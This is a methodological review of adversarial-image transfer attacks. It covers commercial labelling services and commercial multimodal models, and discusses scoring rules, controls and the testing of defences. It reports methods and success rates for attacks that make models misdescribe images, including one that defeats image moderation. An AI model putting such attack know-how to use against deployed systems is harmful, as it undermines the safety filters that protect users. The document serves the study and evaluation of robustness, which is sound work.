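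The low averages partly reflect a weak attacker. The surrogates were trained on only ten classes, with about 4,000 images, and a third of the attacks were designed to change the image as little as possible.

### Laboratory findings that did not carry over

Earlier research had found that simpler surrogates transfer better. Against the commercial services, the three ResNet depths did equally well on object classification, but ResNet-18 did better on gender classification. Among VGG surrogates, VGG-16 beat both shallower and deeper versions by about 8 points. Mao and colleagues conclude that a medium depth is best. However, they seem to have trained only one network per VGG depth, so VGG-16's advantage could come from its particular weights.

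An earlier laboratory study had also found that images made on VGG models transfer widely, while those made on other models rarely transfer outside their own family. On the commercial services, no model family dominated. Pretraining the surrogate lowered the misclassification rate by about 2 points and raised the matching rate by about the same amount. If pretraining simply made a surrogate more similar to the victim, both rates should have risen.

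CW's confidence setting, $\kappa$, is the minimum gap required between the logits of the wrong class and the runner-up. In laboratory tests, a larger gap had improved transfer slightly. On Rekognition, raising $\kappa$ from 60 to 200 did not improve transfer from one of the surrogates, and the attack succeeded on fewer images. A logit gap is also a poor measure of confidence, because doubling all of a network's logits doubles the gap without changing any decision. The gap between the two classes' probabilities predicted success better.

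Mao and colleagues say their matching rates contradict the earlier finding that targeted images almost never transfer with their target labels. The contradiction is weak because they treat whatever wrong class the surrogate predicted as the target, so the matching rate measures whether two models make the same mistake. There were also only ten classes to choose from. CW and BLB, which did aim at a chosen class, had average matching rates of about 4%, compared with 9% for FGSM.

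One laboratory ranking did hold on the services, where FGSM outperformed PGD and PGD outperformed CW. The regression results imply average misclassification rates of about 21%, 14% and 9%, respectively, across the four services. Mao and colleagues therefore recommend FGSM as the first test of a service, but this advice is out of date because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, the study covers only conventional attacks from before 2017. None of the nine attacks uses momentum, input augmentation or a feature-based loss.

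FGSM may also have performed best because it makes larger changes. Across the nine attacks, the correlation between the misclassification rate and the perturbation's L2 norm was above 0.8, compared with at most 0.41 for the L∞ norm.

### Scoring rules on Google Cloud Vision

Later studies tested newer attacks on Google's service, but each used its own success rule. *Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduced DRA, which uses a fine-tuned surrogate. Their comparison includes "Simple", the targeted attack by Zhao, Liu and Larson. Qin and colleagues tested the late-start version of RAP against a baseline that combines momentum, TI, DI and Admix. All the attacks in the table except GAPF used a ResNet-50 surrogate.

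| Study | What counts as success | Images | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Top label differs from the original top label | 100 per attack | PGD 55%, DI 65%, GAPF 94% |
| Zhu and colleagues, untargeted | True class is missing from the list | 500, correctly labelled before the attack | PGD 50.6%, Simple 51.8%, DRA 86.6% |
| Zhu and colleagues, targeted | Target class is anywhere in the list | The same 500 | PGD 8.2%, Simple 19.4%, DRA 48.6% |
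| Qin and colleagues, targeted | Target class is among ten labels | 500 | Baseline 232 images (46.4%), RAP 342 (68.4%) |

PGD's two untargeted success rates, 55% and 50.6%, measure different events. When Hosseini and colleagues submitted a photograph of a gazelle, Google's top two labels were "mammal" (92%) and "gazelle" (91%). An attack that lowered the first score by two points would swap the labels. Zhao and colleagues would count that as a success, even though both labels are still right, while Zhu and colleagues would count it as a failure. Their verdicts would be reversed if the attack made the service label the animal a leopard, so that "gazelle" and similar labels disappeared but "mammal" stayed on top. Neither rule is always stricter than the other, so one rate can't be converted into the other.

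The targeted rules give the attacker several chances, because the target class can appear anywhere in the list. If Google put "gazelle" first and "corn" tenth, an attack aimed at "corn" would still count as a success. That ranking might be enough to make the picture appear in a search for corn, but it wouldn't work against a program that uses only the top label.

Qin et al. and Zhu et al. merged similar classes by hand because Google's labels don't match ImageNet's. Broader merged classes make the attack easier. If "terrier" and "dog" counted as the same class, a photograph of a poodle labelled "dog" would match the target "terrier" without any attack. Counting how often unmodified photographs match the target class would reveal this.

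Even two studies with nearly the same rule are hard to compare. Qin and colleagues' baseline reached 46.4%, while Simple reached only 19.4% in Zhu and colleagues' test, although both attacks use DI, TI and momentum. The baseline also uses Admix, which probably explains part of the gap, since it raised targeted success on DenseNet-121 from 74.9% to 91.4% in Qin and colleagues' laboratory tests. Differences in which classes the studies merged, or a change in Google's model, could explain some of the rest.

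Comparisons within each study are safer. RAP's lead of 110 images is far larger than sampling error, though RAP also used several times as many gradients as its baseline. In the study with only 100 images per attack, sampling error could explain DI's 10-point lead over PGD but not GAPF's 39-point lead.

### The random-noise control

Under the label-change rule that Zhao and colleagues used, an unmodified photograph scores zero by definition, so their table lists Google's clean accuracy as 100%. This removes the floor set by errors on clean images, but not the floor set by noise, because almost any disturbance can swap the first two labels when they are a point apart. PGD's 55% therefore includes both changes that depend on the attack's particular pattern and changes that any noise of that size would cause. The table has no row for random noise, so the size of each part is unknown.

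Random noise can affect Google's service. Hosseini and colleagues added impulse noise, which sets randomly chosen pixel values to 0 or 255, to 100 ImageNet photographs. They raised the share of affected values in steps of 5% until the service returned completely different labels. This took 14.25% on average and at most 35%. However, noise at 14.25% has an RMS change of at least 48 levels, three times the largest change that a 16/255 budget allows for any single value. Requiring completely different labels is also much stricter than requiring a different top label. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often noise within 16/255 would change the top label.

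Mao and colleagues came closer to an equal-size control by moving every pixel value up or down by 0.1 at random, trying up to 1,000 random patterns per photograph until one fooled the surrogate. Google misclassified 39.1% of the resulting images, Baidu 36.7%, Alibaba 25.4% and Rekognition 16.5%. The average is 29%, compared with about 21% for FGSM on ResNet surrogates and 31% on VGG surrogates, with the same 0.1 limit on pixel changes.

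They take this as evidence that a large L2 norm helps transfer, but it could equally mean that much of what they counted as transfer was damage from heavy noise. The comparison is an imperfect control, though, because they kept only noise that fooled the surrogate. This probably favours photographs that are easy to misclassify, and it makes the choice of noise pattern depend partly on the surrogate.

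Zhao and colleagues' results also give some reason to suspect a general disturbance of the image. DI fools DenseNet-121 far more often than AA does, but on Google's service DI scores 65% and AA 67%. Across all 25 attack versions, including PGD, the Google score correlates at only 0.27 with success on DenseNet-121. Its correlation with PSNR is −0.62, so attacks that make larger changes tend to score higher. But its correlation with success on ViT-B is 0.70, which would also fit genuine transfer to a model very unlike the surrogate.

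A proper control would add noise of equal size to the same photographs. For each adversarial image, the researcher can keep the size of every pixel change and choose its sign at random. Apart from clipping at 0 and 255, the noise then has the same L∞ norm, L2 norm and PSNR as the attack. If the noise changed the top label on 40 of 100 photographs and PGD changed it on 55, the attack's pattern would account for a net gain of only 15 percentage points.

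A control perturbation with random signs is fine-grained noise, which resizing weakens most, so the control could be too easy to beat. Mirroring each adversarial perturbation left to right before adding it to the photograph would give a control with the same size and smoothness. If the mirrored perturbation worked as well as the original, the attack would not depend on where the objects are in the photograph. The researcher should also submit each unmodified photograph twice, in case the service doesn't always give the same answer.

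### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent transfer tests on labelling services are few and mostly small:

- *Everywhere Attack* (2025) reports targeted results on Google Cloud Vision for 100 images, using the same kind of rule as Qin and colleagues. Google's service was much harder to attack than the laboratory models.
- *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) reports that attacking a selection of surrogates beat an ordinary ensemble on both Google's and Baidu's services.
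- *DP-TRAE* (2025) reports 92% success on 50 images against Baidu's top three labels. The attack also queries the service, so this is not a pure transfer rate, though many images succeeded before the queries were finished.
- *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* scores 60 images on Baidu's service in two ways, by whether the top label is wrong and by whether all of the top five are. Its attack leads by at least 5 points under both rules, but on 60 images 5 points is only three images.

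*Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) is more informative because it includes the services' accuracy on unmodified photographs. The table shows the percentage of images the services labelled correctly for four of the nine attacks. GRA is a gradient-based attack from 2023.

| Images | Alibaba | Tencent | Baidu | Huawei |
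|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 81.3 | 47.0 | 48.5 | 64.3 |
| MI-FGSM | 44.8 | 24.7 | 29.7 | 25.0 |
| VMI-FGSM | 35.4 | 22.8 | 23.6 | 47.0 |
| RAP | 22.6 | 20.6 | 18.8 | 47.2 |
| GRA | 25.3 | 17.5 | 14.6 | 34.2 |

RAP reduced accuracy to similar levels on Alibaba and Tencent, 22.6% and 20.6%. Alibaba's accuracy fell by 58.7 points and Tencent's by only 26.4, because Tencent already mislabelled more than half of the unmodified photographs. Some of the labels counted as errors may be reasonable ones that don't match ImageNet's.

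MI-FGSM is 22 points stronger than VMI-FGSM on Huawei, which is odd because VMI-FGSM beats it on the other three services. Huawei may have changed its model between the two tests, or one of the tests may contain a mistake. Resubmitting both sets of images on the same day would help to settle this.

Transfer tests from 2026 on labelling services are hard to find. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) tests services from Imagga, Google, Tencent and Baidu, but with a query attack. It compares its attack with only one rival method on these services because of the cost of commercial calls.

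## Tests against commercial multimodal models

A multimodal model such as GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 takes a picture and a text prompt and answers in free text. Labelling services return labels, but with a multimodal model the researcher has to decide whether a sentence counts as a successful attack. Most recent studies use another language model as the judge.

### From a description to a success rate

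The usual test is a targeted attack in which researchers pair each source photograph with an unrelated target photograph, then perturb the source so that the victim model will describe it as if it were the target. The sources are usually the 1,000 images from the NIPS 2017 competition, and the targets come from MSCOCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The surrogates are mostly versions of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions.

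The victim receives a prompt such as "Describe this image", once with the adversarial image and once with the target photograph. The judge, often GPT-4o, reads the two descriptions and rates their similarity from 0 to 1. If $f(x)$ is the victim's description of an image and $J$ is the judge's score, the success rate at threshold $\tau$ is

$$\mathrm{ASR}(\tau) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big(J(f(x'_i),\, f(x^{\text{target}}_i)) > \tau\big)$$

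Most papers set $\tau$ to 0.5 and also report the average score. Suppose two attacks get these scores on the same ten pairs:

| | Scores | Average | Above 0.5 | Above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0, 0 | 0.42 | 40% | 40% |
| Attack B | 0.7, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 0.42 | 50% | 0% |

A and B have equal averages, but B does better at a threshold of 0.5 and A does better at 0.7. If a score of exactly 0.5 also counted, B would reach 60%.

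Papers differ on whether a score of exactly 0.5 counts as a success. Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, require a score above 0.5, while *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, which introduces the IAU-FOA attack, accepts 0.5. The judge's instructions are ambiguous because 0.5 falls in two bands, 0.3 to 0.5 (related but not highly similar) and 0.5 to 0.7 (the same subject with details missing).

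Many scores lie close to the success threshold. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the one behind TransferAttack) tested an earlier attack, M-Attack, on GPT-5.4. Its success rate was 23.0% at a threshold of 0.5 and 9.8% at 0.6, so more than half of the successes at 0.5 scored between the two thresholds.

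The instructions also tell the judge not to penalize extra information that doesn't contradict the other text. If the target shows a fire hydrant and the victim model outputs "a harp next to a fire hydrant", the reply could pass even though the model still detects the harp.

### Stricter thresholds

Yuan and colleagues introduced FRA-Attack in May 2026 and scored it and seven earlier methods at four thresholds. The table gives success rates on Claude Opus 4.6. The first four methods were tested on 100 pairs and the rest on 1,000.

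| Attack | 0.3 | 0.5 (main) | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttackVLM | 6.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| AdvDiffVLM | 7.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| SSA-CWA | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| AnyAttack | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| M-Attack | 80.5% | 49.2% | 29.1% | 3.0% |
| FOA-Attack | 82.7% | 51.3% | 33.2% | 4.1% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 92.2% | 64.5% | 45.4% | 6.5% |
| FRA-Attack | 94.2% | 76.8% | 58.5% | 12.1% |

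At a threshold of 0.9, the first four methods score 0.0% on all six standard commercial models in the test. They score only 0% or 1% on each model at 0.5, so the stricter threshold explains little of their failure. With 100 pairs, a score of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%.

M-Attack's success rate on the same replies is 80.5% or 3.0%, depending on the threshold for success. FRA-Attack succeeds 1.2 times as often as M-Attack at a threshold of 0.3 and four times as often at 0.9.

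The methods keep nearly the same order at all four thresholds. Yuan and colleagues write that the order never changes, but on Gemini 2.5 Flash, FRA-Attack leads M-Attack-V2 by 67.4% to 65.9% at a threshold of 0.5 and trails it by 45.5% to 48.6% at 0.7.

A threshold of 0.9 may be too strict to be useful. Under the judge's instructions, a score of 1.0 is only for texts that are nearly identical in meaning, and 0.8 to 0.9 is for highly related descriptions of the same subject. Two accurate descriptions of one photograph could easily score below 0.9. Researchers could estimate the highest success rate any attack could reach by asking the victim model to describe each target photograph twice and scoring the similarity of the two answers. If only 40% of those pairs passed 0.9, FRA-Attack's 12.1% would be about 30% of that maximum.

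### Results from August to October 2026

The IAU-FOA paper, from October 2026, reports results on some of the newest models in this literature. The tests took place in August and used 1,000 pairs per model, a perturbation budget of 16/255 and 300 steps. The models were asked for a description of no more than 25 words, and GPT-4o was the judge.

| Victim | M-Attack-V2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|
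| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.5% | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.6% | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9% | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3% | 71.3% | 81.2% |
| **Average** | 41.7% | 45.2% | 66.7% |

IAU-FOA's average is 21.5 points above that of MPCAttack, the best earlier method. But three of the five victim models are versions of GPT-5.6, where the lead is largest. Weighting each provider equally gives averages of 71.9% and 56.1%, a lead of 15.8 points. The lead on Claude Opus 5 is only 7.3 points. Some of the lead may also come from using more computation, because IAU-FOA averages gradients over several altered copies of the image at each step.

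One strength of the August test is that the researchers hadn't tuned the attack on these five models. On the six commercial models they did use for tuning, IAU-FOA scores 85.5% on 100 pairs but 75.0% on 1,000. The other two attacks also score about 10 points lower on 1,000 pairs. MPCAttack drops from 69.0% to 58.9%, and M-Attack-V2 from 63.8% to 53.7%. The 100 pairs were therefore probably easier than the full set, so comparing one attack's result on 100 pairs with another's on 1,000 would favor the first attack by about 10 points.

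*One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) reports even higher rates for O-Attack, which averages 77.1% over ten commercial models, compared with 65.5% for the strongest earlier method. On GPT-5.4, O-Attack scores 77.2%, while IAU-FOA scores 67.2% in the October paper. But the older attacks also score higher on GPT-5.4 in the September paper than in the October one. O-Attack leads M-Attack-V2 by 30.7 points in the September paper, and IAU-FOA leads it by 28.9 in the October paper, so there is little evidence that either O-Attack or IAU-FOA is better than the other on this model.

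Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, report success rates of up to 97% for an attack that queries the victim while making the image, and up to 93% for a version that doesn't. Only the second figure measures pure transfer. Both are best cases, so neither is comparable to an average over several models.

### One attack in five papers

M-Attack is a useful check on all these numbers because many papers rerun it. Five studies from 2026 used it with a budget of 16/255 and a threshold of 0.5. One of them, *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), introduced MPCAttack and comes from a different group than TA-Bench.

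| Study | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 | Claude 4.6 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPCAttack, Li and colleagues | 57.6% | – | – | 17.3% |
| FRA-Attack, Yuan and colleagues | – | 23.4% | 49.2% (Opus), 42.1% (Sonnet) | – |
| PRAF-Attack, Wang and colleagues | 68.1% | 23.0% | 44.2% | 53.8% |
| O-Attack, Nie and colleagues | – | 29.1% | 42.8% | – |
| IAU-FOA | – | 21.9% | 42.5% (Sonnet) | 56.9% |

Three of the four results on GPT-5.4 are within 1.5 points of each other, although their prompts ranged from an open "Describe this image" to one with a 20-word limit. The fourth, 29.1%, is about 6 points higher than the others, which is more than sampling error can explain with 1,000 pairs.

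Nie and colleagues' result for M-Attack on Claude 4.6 matches the others, whereas a more lenient judge should have raised that score as well as the one on GPT-5.4. The cause may therefore be specific to GPT-5.4, such as a different version of the model or different request settings. That would not explain why M-Attack-V2 and MPCAttack score about 10 points or more higher on Claude 4.6 in Nie and colleagues' tests than elsewhere. For M-Attack-V2, the code may differ, since the public version also retrieves photographs similar to the target. Yuan and colleagues switched this off, while Nie and colleagues used the original implementations.

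The largest gap is on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a downloadable open model rather than a commercial service. M-Attack succeeds on 17.3% of images in a study by Li and colleagues and on more than 50% in two others. The provider can't have changed a downloaded model between tests, so the difference must come from the images, the software or the scoring. Overly strict scoring is unlikely, because Li and colleagues got much higher rates on the other open models, including 68.1% on InternVL3-8B. Image handling is a more likely cause. In a test by Yuan and colleagues, a light blur cut FRA-Attack's success on GPT-5.4 from about 44% to 3%, so a small difference in how the software resizes images could have a large effect.

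AdvDiffVLM varies even more in relative terms. On GPT-5.4, it scores 0.0% in Yuan and colleagues' tests, 11.6% in the PRAF-Attack paper and 11.2% in the IAU-FOA paper. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, it scores 1.0% in Yuan and colleagues' tests and 27.7% in the IAU-FOA paper. The likely cause here is the perturbation budget. Yuan and colleagues held every attack to 16/255, while in the other two studies AdvDiffVLM could exceed that limit. In the PRAF-Attack paper, its images have an average PSNR of 21.9 dB, below the 24.0 dB minimum possible under a 16/255 limit. Running AdvDiffVLM on one set of images with and without the limit would test this explanation.

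Attacks being compared can also use different surrogates without the reader noticing. The IAU-FOA paper states that M-Attack and most other baselines used the same five surrogates as the new attack. Wang and colleagues tested M-Attack on InternVL3-78B and got 43.1% with its original three CLIP models and 66.1% with all five. The IAU-FOA paper reports 44.0%, close to the three-model result. M-Attack-V2's figures follow the same pattern, so these baselines may have kept their original surrogates. If so, part of IAU-FOA's lead over them comes from the choice of surrogates. This wouldn't affect its lead over MPCAttack, which uses all five by default.

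### When the victim writes the reference

In the usual protocol, the victim model describes both the adversarial image and the target photograph, which is useful because the two descriptions share a vocabulary and level of detail. But the standard for success then depends on the victim. A model that describes most photographs as "people outdoors" will produce matching descriptions without any attack.

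In Yuan and colleagues' tests on Gemma 3 27B, another open model, the four attacks that fail almost everywhere else succeed on 9% to 16% of images at a threshold of 0.5, and on 54% to 68% at 0.3. At 0.9, AttackVLM scores 10.0% and FRA-Attack 9.5%. The four attacks probably did not really work on Gemma alone. Gemma may have given very general answers, or the same unhelpful reply to both pictures, such as a request to upload an image. The judge would rate two such replies as nearly identical.

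As with the labelling services, scoring the unmodified source photographs against their targets would reveal this problem. The failed attacks on the commercial models are an accidental control, and their rates of 0% to 1% suggest that chance matches are rare there.

Human captions are an alternative reference. Li and colleagues used them for Flickr30K, a set of photographs with five captions each. On GPT-4o, M-Attack's success rate was 9.7% there, compared with 57.6% on the NIPS images with captions written by the victim model. MPCAttack's rate fell from 78.4% to 23.2%. On Claude 3.5, however, M-Attack's rate rose from 3.5% to 8.9%. The researchers suggest that a model's description may not cover everything in the human captions. But the photographs changed along with the captions, so the comparison can't show how much of the drop is due to the reference. Scoring one set of replies against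 both kinds of caption would separate the two effects.

Li and colleagues also measured untargeted success, which they define as a similarity below 0.5 between the descriptions of the adversarial image and the original. By this measure, M-Attack succeeds on 91.7% of images against GPT-4o, compared with 57.6% on the targeted test. If both tests used the same images, GPT-4o described at least 34% of them in a way that matched neither the original nor the target.

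The untargeted rule needs its own control, the similarity between two descriptions of the same unmodified photograph, because a model can describe it in two quite different ways. The CoA attack has an untargeted success rate of 36.1% on Claude 3.5 but 5.1% on GPT-5, and its targeted rate is 0.1% on both. Without the control, it is unclear whether CoA disrupts Claude 3.5 or whether that model's descriptions vary more.

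### Checking the judge

Yuan and colleagues and the IAU-FOA paper used GPT-4o as the judge, while Li and colleagues name the smaller GPT-4o-mini. The judges' instructions also differ in details to which language models can be sensitive, such as the order of the texts. Yuan and colleagues put the adversarial description first, while Wang and colleagues put it second.

None of the papers on FRA-Attack, PRAF-Attack and MPCAttack reports comparing the judge's scores with human ratings. The closest is a keyword test by Yuan and colleagues. GPT-4o picks up to three nouns from the target's description, and the researchers check whether those nouns or their synonyms appear in the description of the adversarial image. On 100 pairs, M-Attack's success rate on GPT-5.4 is 58% if one keyword is enough, 35% if most must appear and 6% if all must.

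A language model chooses the keywords for this check, so Yuan and colleagues are too generous in calling it judgment-free. FRA-Attack usually comes first by this measure too, so the ranking doesn't depend only on the similarity score. On GPT-5.4, however, M-Attack-V2 beats FRA-Attack by 54% to 52% when most keywords must appear, and loses by 11% to 20% when all must appear. With 100 pairs, only the second difference is large enough to deserve much attention.

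A human check would not need to be large. Researchers could draw a few hundred pairs of descriptions, with extra ones near the threshold, and ask people who don't know which attack produced them whether both describe the same main subject. If the judge accepts a share $s$ of the true matches and a share $e$ of the non-matches, a true success rate $p$ appears as

$$p_{\text{measured}} = s\,p + e\,(1-p)$$

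With $e$ at 1%, a true rate of 30% would appear as 29.2% if the judge accepted 95% of true matches, and as 23.2% if it accepted 75%. Two reasonable judges could therefore give rates as far apart as those in the studies of M-Attack on GPT-5.4. The choice of judge would most affect attacks that produce many borderline descriptions, so the check should cover each attack separately.

### Questions with known answers

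Some tests avoid using a judge by asking questions with known answers. Nie and colleagues used 300 source photographs from VQA v2, a set of pictures with questions and human answers, and counted how often the model's answer exactly matched the known one. O-Attack reduced the exact-match rate from 55.1% to 16.3% on GPT-5.4 and from 38.8% to 6.5% on Claude 4.6.

Claude 4.6 was already wrong on 61.2% of the unmodified photographs, so here too attack success is better measured only on images that the model answered correctly before the attack. The published rates imply that O-Attack turned at least 70% of GPT-5.4's correct answers and 83% of Claude 4.6's into wrong ones. Many of the errors on unmodified photographs may be correct answers that exact matching rejected because they were worded differently.

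Nie and colleagues also tested image moderation, where the model decides whether a picture contains a stated kind of unsafe content. The attack reduced the share of unsafe pictures that Claude Opus 4.8 detected from 65.7% to 1.0%, and the share that GPT-5.5 detected from 76.3% to 9.1%. These results are easier to interpret than a similarity score because each picture has a label, the task resembles a real use, and the paper gives the detection rate without an attack.

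Yes-or-no questions introduce a different bias. From MME, a benchmark of such questions, Li and colleagues used only those whose correct answer is "yes". M-Attack on Claude 3.5 had a targeted success rate of 4.4% and an untargeted success rate of 59.6%. A model that tends to answer "no" when a picture looks odd would produce this combination, since "no" counts as a failure for the targeted attack and a success for the untargeted one. Including questions whose correct answer is "no" would help, but the researchers left them out because many didn't fit their images.

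For open descriptions, a correctness filter takes more work. The researcher can keep only pairs where the victim's descriptions of the unmodified source and the target each agree with a human caption and don't already match each other. This also removes refusals and failed uploads. The paper should still report how many pairs it removed, since a model that often refuses will be tested on a small and unusual set.

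### Changing models and missing records

A model's provider is a poor guide to how vulnerable the model is. In Li and colleagues' tests, MPCAttack succeeded on 88.0% of images on GPT-5 and 8.2% on Claude 3.5. In the IAU-FOA paper's August tests, the same attack succeeded on 25.0% to 31.5% of images on the GPT-5.6 models and 68.3% on Claude Opus 5. Differences between the studies could explain part of this reversal, but not changes this large in both directions.

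Even a version number can be too vague to identify the model tested. Wang and colleagues list a victim as "Claude-4.6", which could mean Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6, and Yuan and colleagues found a 7-point difference between those two models for M-Attack. The reasoning setting seems to matter less. Turning reasoning on changed FRA-Attack's success rate from 44.5% to 46.1% on GPT-5.4 and from 76.8% to 74.0% on Claude Opus 4.6. Nie and colleagues report that O-Attack's success rate on GPT-5.5 rose from 64% to 70% at high reasoning effort, and conclude that reasoning can strengthen the attack. If that test used only 100 pairs, the increase could easily be due to chance.

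A later researcher can't rerun a commercial model that its provider has changed or withdrawn, so the records from the original test are all that remains. For each image, they should include:

- the exact model identifier, the date and time, and all request settings, including reasoning effort and image resolution
- the full prompt, with any system instructions
- the file that the researcher submitted, after resizing and compression
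- the victim's raw replies to the adversarial image, the unmodified source and the target
- the judge's identifier, instructions and score
- any refusal, error or repeated request, and how the researcher counted it.

Anyone with the raw replies could apply a different threshold, use a newer judge or ask people to rate the descriptions, without querying the original model again. Including an open model with fixed weights in each round of tests would help separate changes in the victim models from changes in the method. If M-Attack's success rate on a downloaded copy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B changed between two rounds that used the same images, the software or the judge would have to be the cause.

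## Using transfer attacks to test defences

Researchers usually test a new defence with white-box attacks, reasoning that a model that withstands an attacker with full access should withstand anyone else. They can use a transfer attack to check whether the white-box attack was too weak, though a failed transfer attack doesn't prove that the white-box attack was strong enough.

### Checking a white-box result

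Robust accuracy is the share of images that a model classifies correctly whatever change the attacker makes within the budget:

$$\mathrm{RA}(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\; \min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} \mathbf{1}\big(f(x_i+\delta) = y_i\big)$$

Djilani and colleagues note that computing robust accuracy exactly is generally intractable. An attack tries only a few of the allowed changes to each image, so the accuracy measured under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy.

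An attacker with full access can do everything a transfer attacker can, including making adversarial images on a surrogate model and submitting them to the target. A well-run white-box attack should therefore reduce the model's accuracy at least as much as a transfer attack with the same budget. If the transfer attack reduces accuracy more, something went wrong with the white-box attack.

Suppose a defended model correctly classifies 620 of 1,000 photographs under a white-box attack and 540 under a transfer attack from a surrogate. Robust accuracy is then at most 54%, and the white-box attack missed at least 80 photographs that it could have broken. If the results for each image show that only 480 photographs survive both attacks, that limit falls to 48%, and the white-box attack missed 140. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, suggest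 counting this way, using the best attack for each image.

Comparing the two attacks image by image can expose a weak white-box attack even if its overall success rate is higher. A strong white-box attack will still normally miss a few errors that the transfer attack finds, because no attack finds them all. Both attacks have to use the same victim, images, norm and budget, since a larger budget alone could explain a transfer attack's higher success rate.

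### A defence with hidden gradients

White-box attacks often fail because the defence leaves them without useful gradients. Athalye and colleagues call such gradients obfuscated and describe three causes. An operation such as rounding may have no gradient, or a misleading one. Random choices at test time can make a single gradient unrepresentative. In a very long computation, the gradient may become too small or too large to be useful. In each case the model still has adversarial examples, but following its gradient doesn't lead to them. Transfer attacks avoid this problem because the attacker makes the images on a surrogate and doesn't need the defended model's gradient.

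"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" (2018) examined nine defences from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. New attacks broke six of these completely and one partially, while staying within the limits each defence's paper had set for an attacker.

One of the seven was thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000, because it exceeds the first six thresholds (0.1 to 0.6). Raising the value to 0.69 leaves the code unchanged, so the gradient is zero, while raising it to 0.71 adds another 1. Ordinary gradient steps don't work on such an input, so the designers built a special white-box attack and used it to train and test their model.

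On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of about 8/255, the trained model kept 80% accuracy under the white-box attack. The designers also tried adversarial images transferred from an ordinary adversarially trained model, and these cut accuracy to 67%. The white-box attack had therefore failed to find adversarial examples that existed for at least 13% of the images.

Athalye and colleagues then attacked the model with a method they call BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation). It uses the real encoding to compute the model's output, but substitutes a smooth function when computing the gradient:

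$$\hat{\tau}(x)_k = \min\big(\max(x - k/l,\, 0),\, 1\big)$$

Here $k$ is the position in the code and $l$ the number of levels. Rounding this function up gives back the code, though the paper mistakenly describes rounding down. The smooth function rises steadily above each threshold, so it has a usable gradient there. BPDA cut accuracy to 30%, below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieves without the encoding.

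The transfer test correctly revealed a problem, but the 67% accuracy was still more than twice that under the better attack. A failed transfer test shows that the white-box figure is wrong but does not determine the correct accuracy.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends a transfer test for every new defence. If the defence adds layers to an existing model, the paper suggests the undefended original as a surrogate, because ordinary attacks work reliably on it. It also suggests using a strong adversarially trained model and attacking several surrogates at once.

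### Why surviving transfer attacks proves little

A transfer attack can fail because the victim is robust or because the surrogate has different weaknesses. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) describes how the common test, which transfers attacks from an undefended model to the same model with a defence added, can mislead. If the defence changes which images fool the model, the old adversarial images will fail and the model will look robust, even though other images still fool it.

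Passing the white-box check is not proof either, since both attacks may be weak. Athalye and colleagues list four other signs of hidden gradients:

- A single-step attack beats an iterative one.
- Random search finds adversarial images where a gradient attack finds none.
- An attack with an unlimited budget doesn't reach 100% success.
- A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

They warn that these signs may not catch every case. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers nevertheless began to treat the absence of all five signs as sufficient evidence against gradient obfuscation, particularly for defences that inject random noise into the network.

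RobustBlack, by Djilani and colleagues, shows how much less often black-box attacks can succeed against a defended model than an undefended one. They ran nine transfer attacks and four query attacks on 5,000 ImageNet images, with a perturbation budget of 4/255. On an undefended ResNet-50, 11 of the 13 attacks succeeded more than 40% of the time. On an adversarially trained ResNet-50, all 13 succeeded less than 17% of the time. The success rate of LGV, a transfer attack, fell from 90.1% to 2.9%.

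The next table compares these attacks with AutoAttack, a standard white-box test that needs no manual tuning. All five victims are adversarially trained. Nine of the ten transfer attacks used an undefended WideResNet-50-2 as the surrogate. The tenth, SGM, runs only on ResNet and DenseNet surrogates. Square is a query attack that tries random square-shaped changes.

| Victim | AutoAttack | Best transfer attack | Square |
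|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.53% | 2.27% | 20.58% |
| ResNet-50 | 43.84% | 2.92% | 16.05% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 42.87% | 2.78% | 15.09% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 28.01% | 1.04% | 8.90% |
| Swin-L | 25.98% | 1.14% | 8.65% |

On ResNet-50, AutoAttack succeeds 15 times as often as the best transfer attack. The transfer results alone would make the model look almost invulnerable at this budget.

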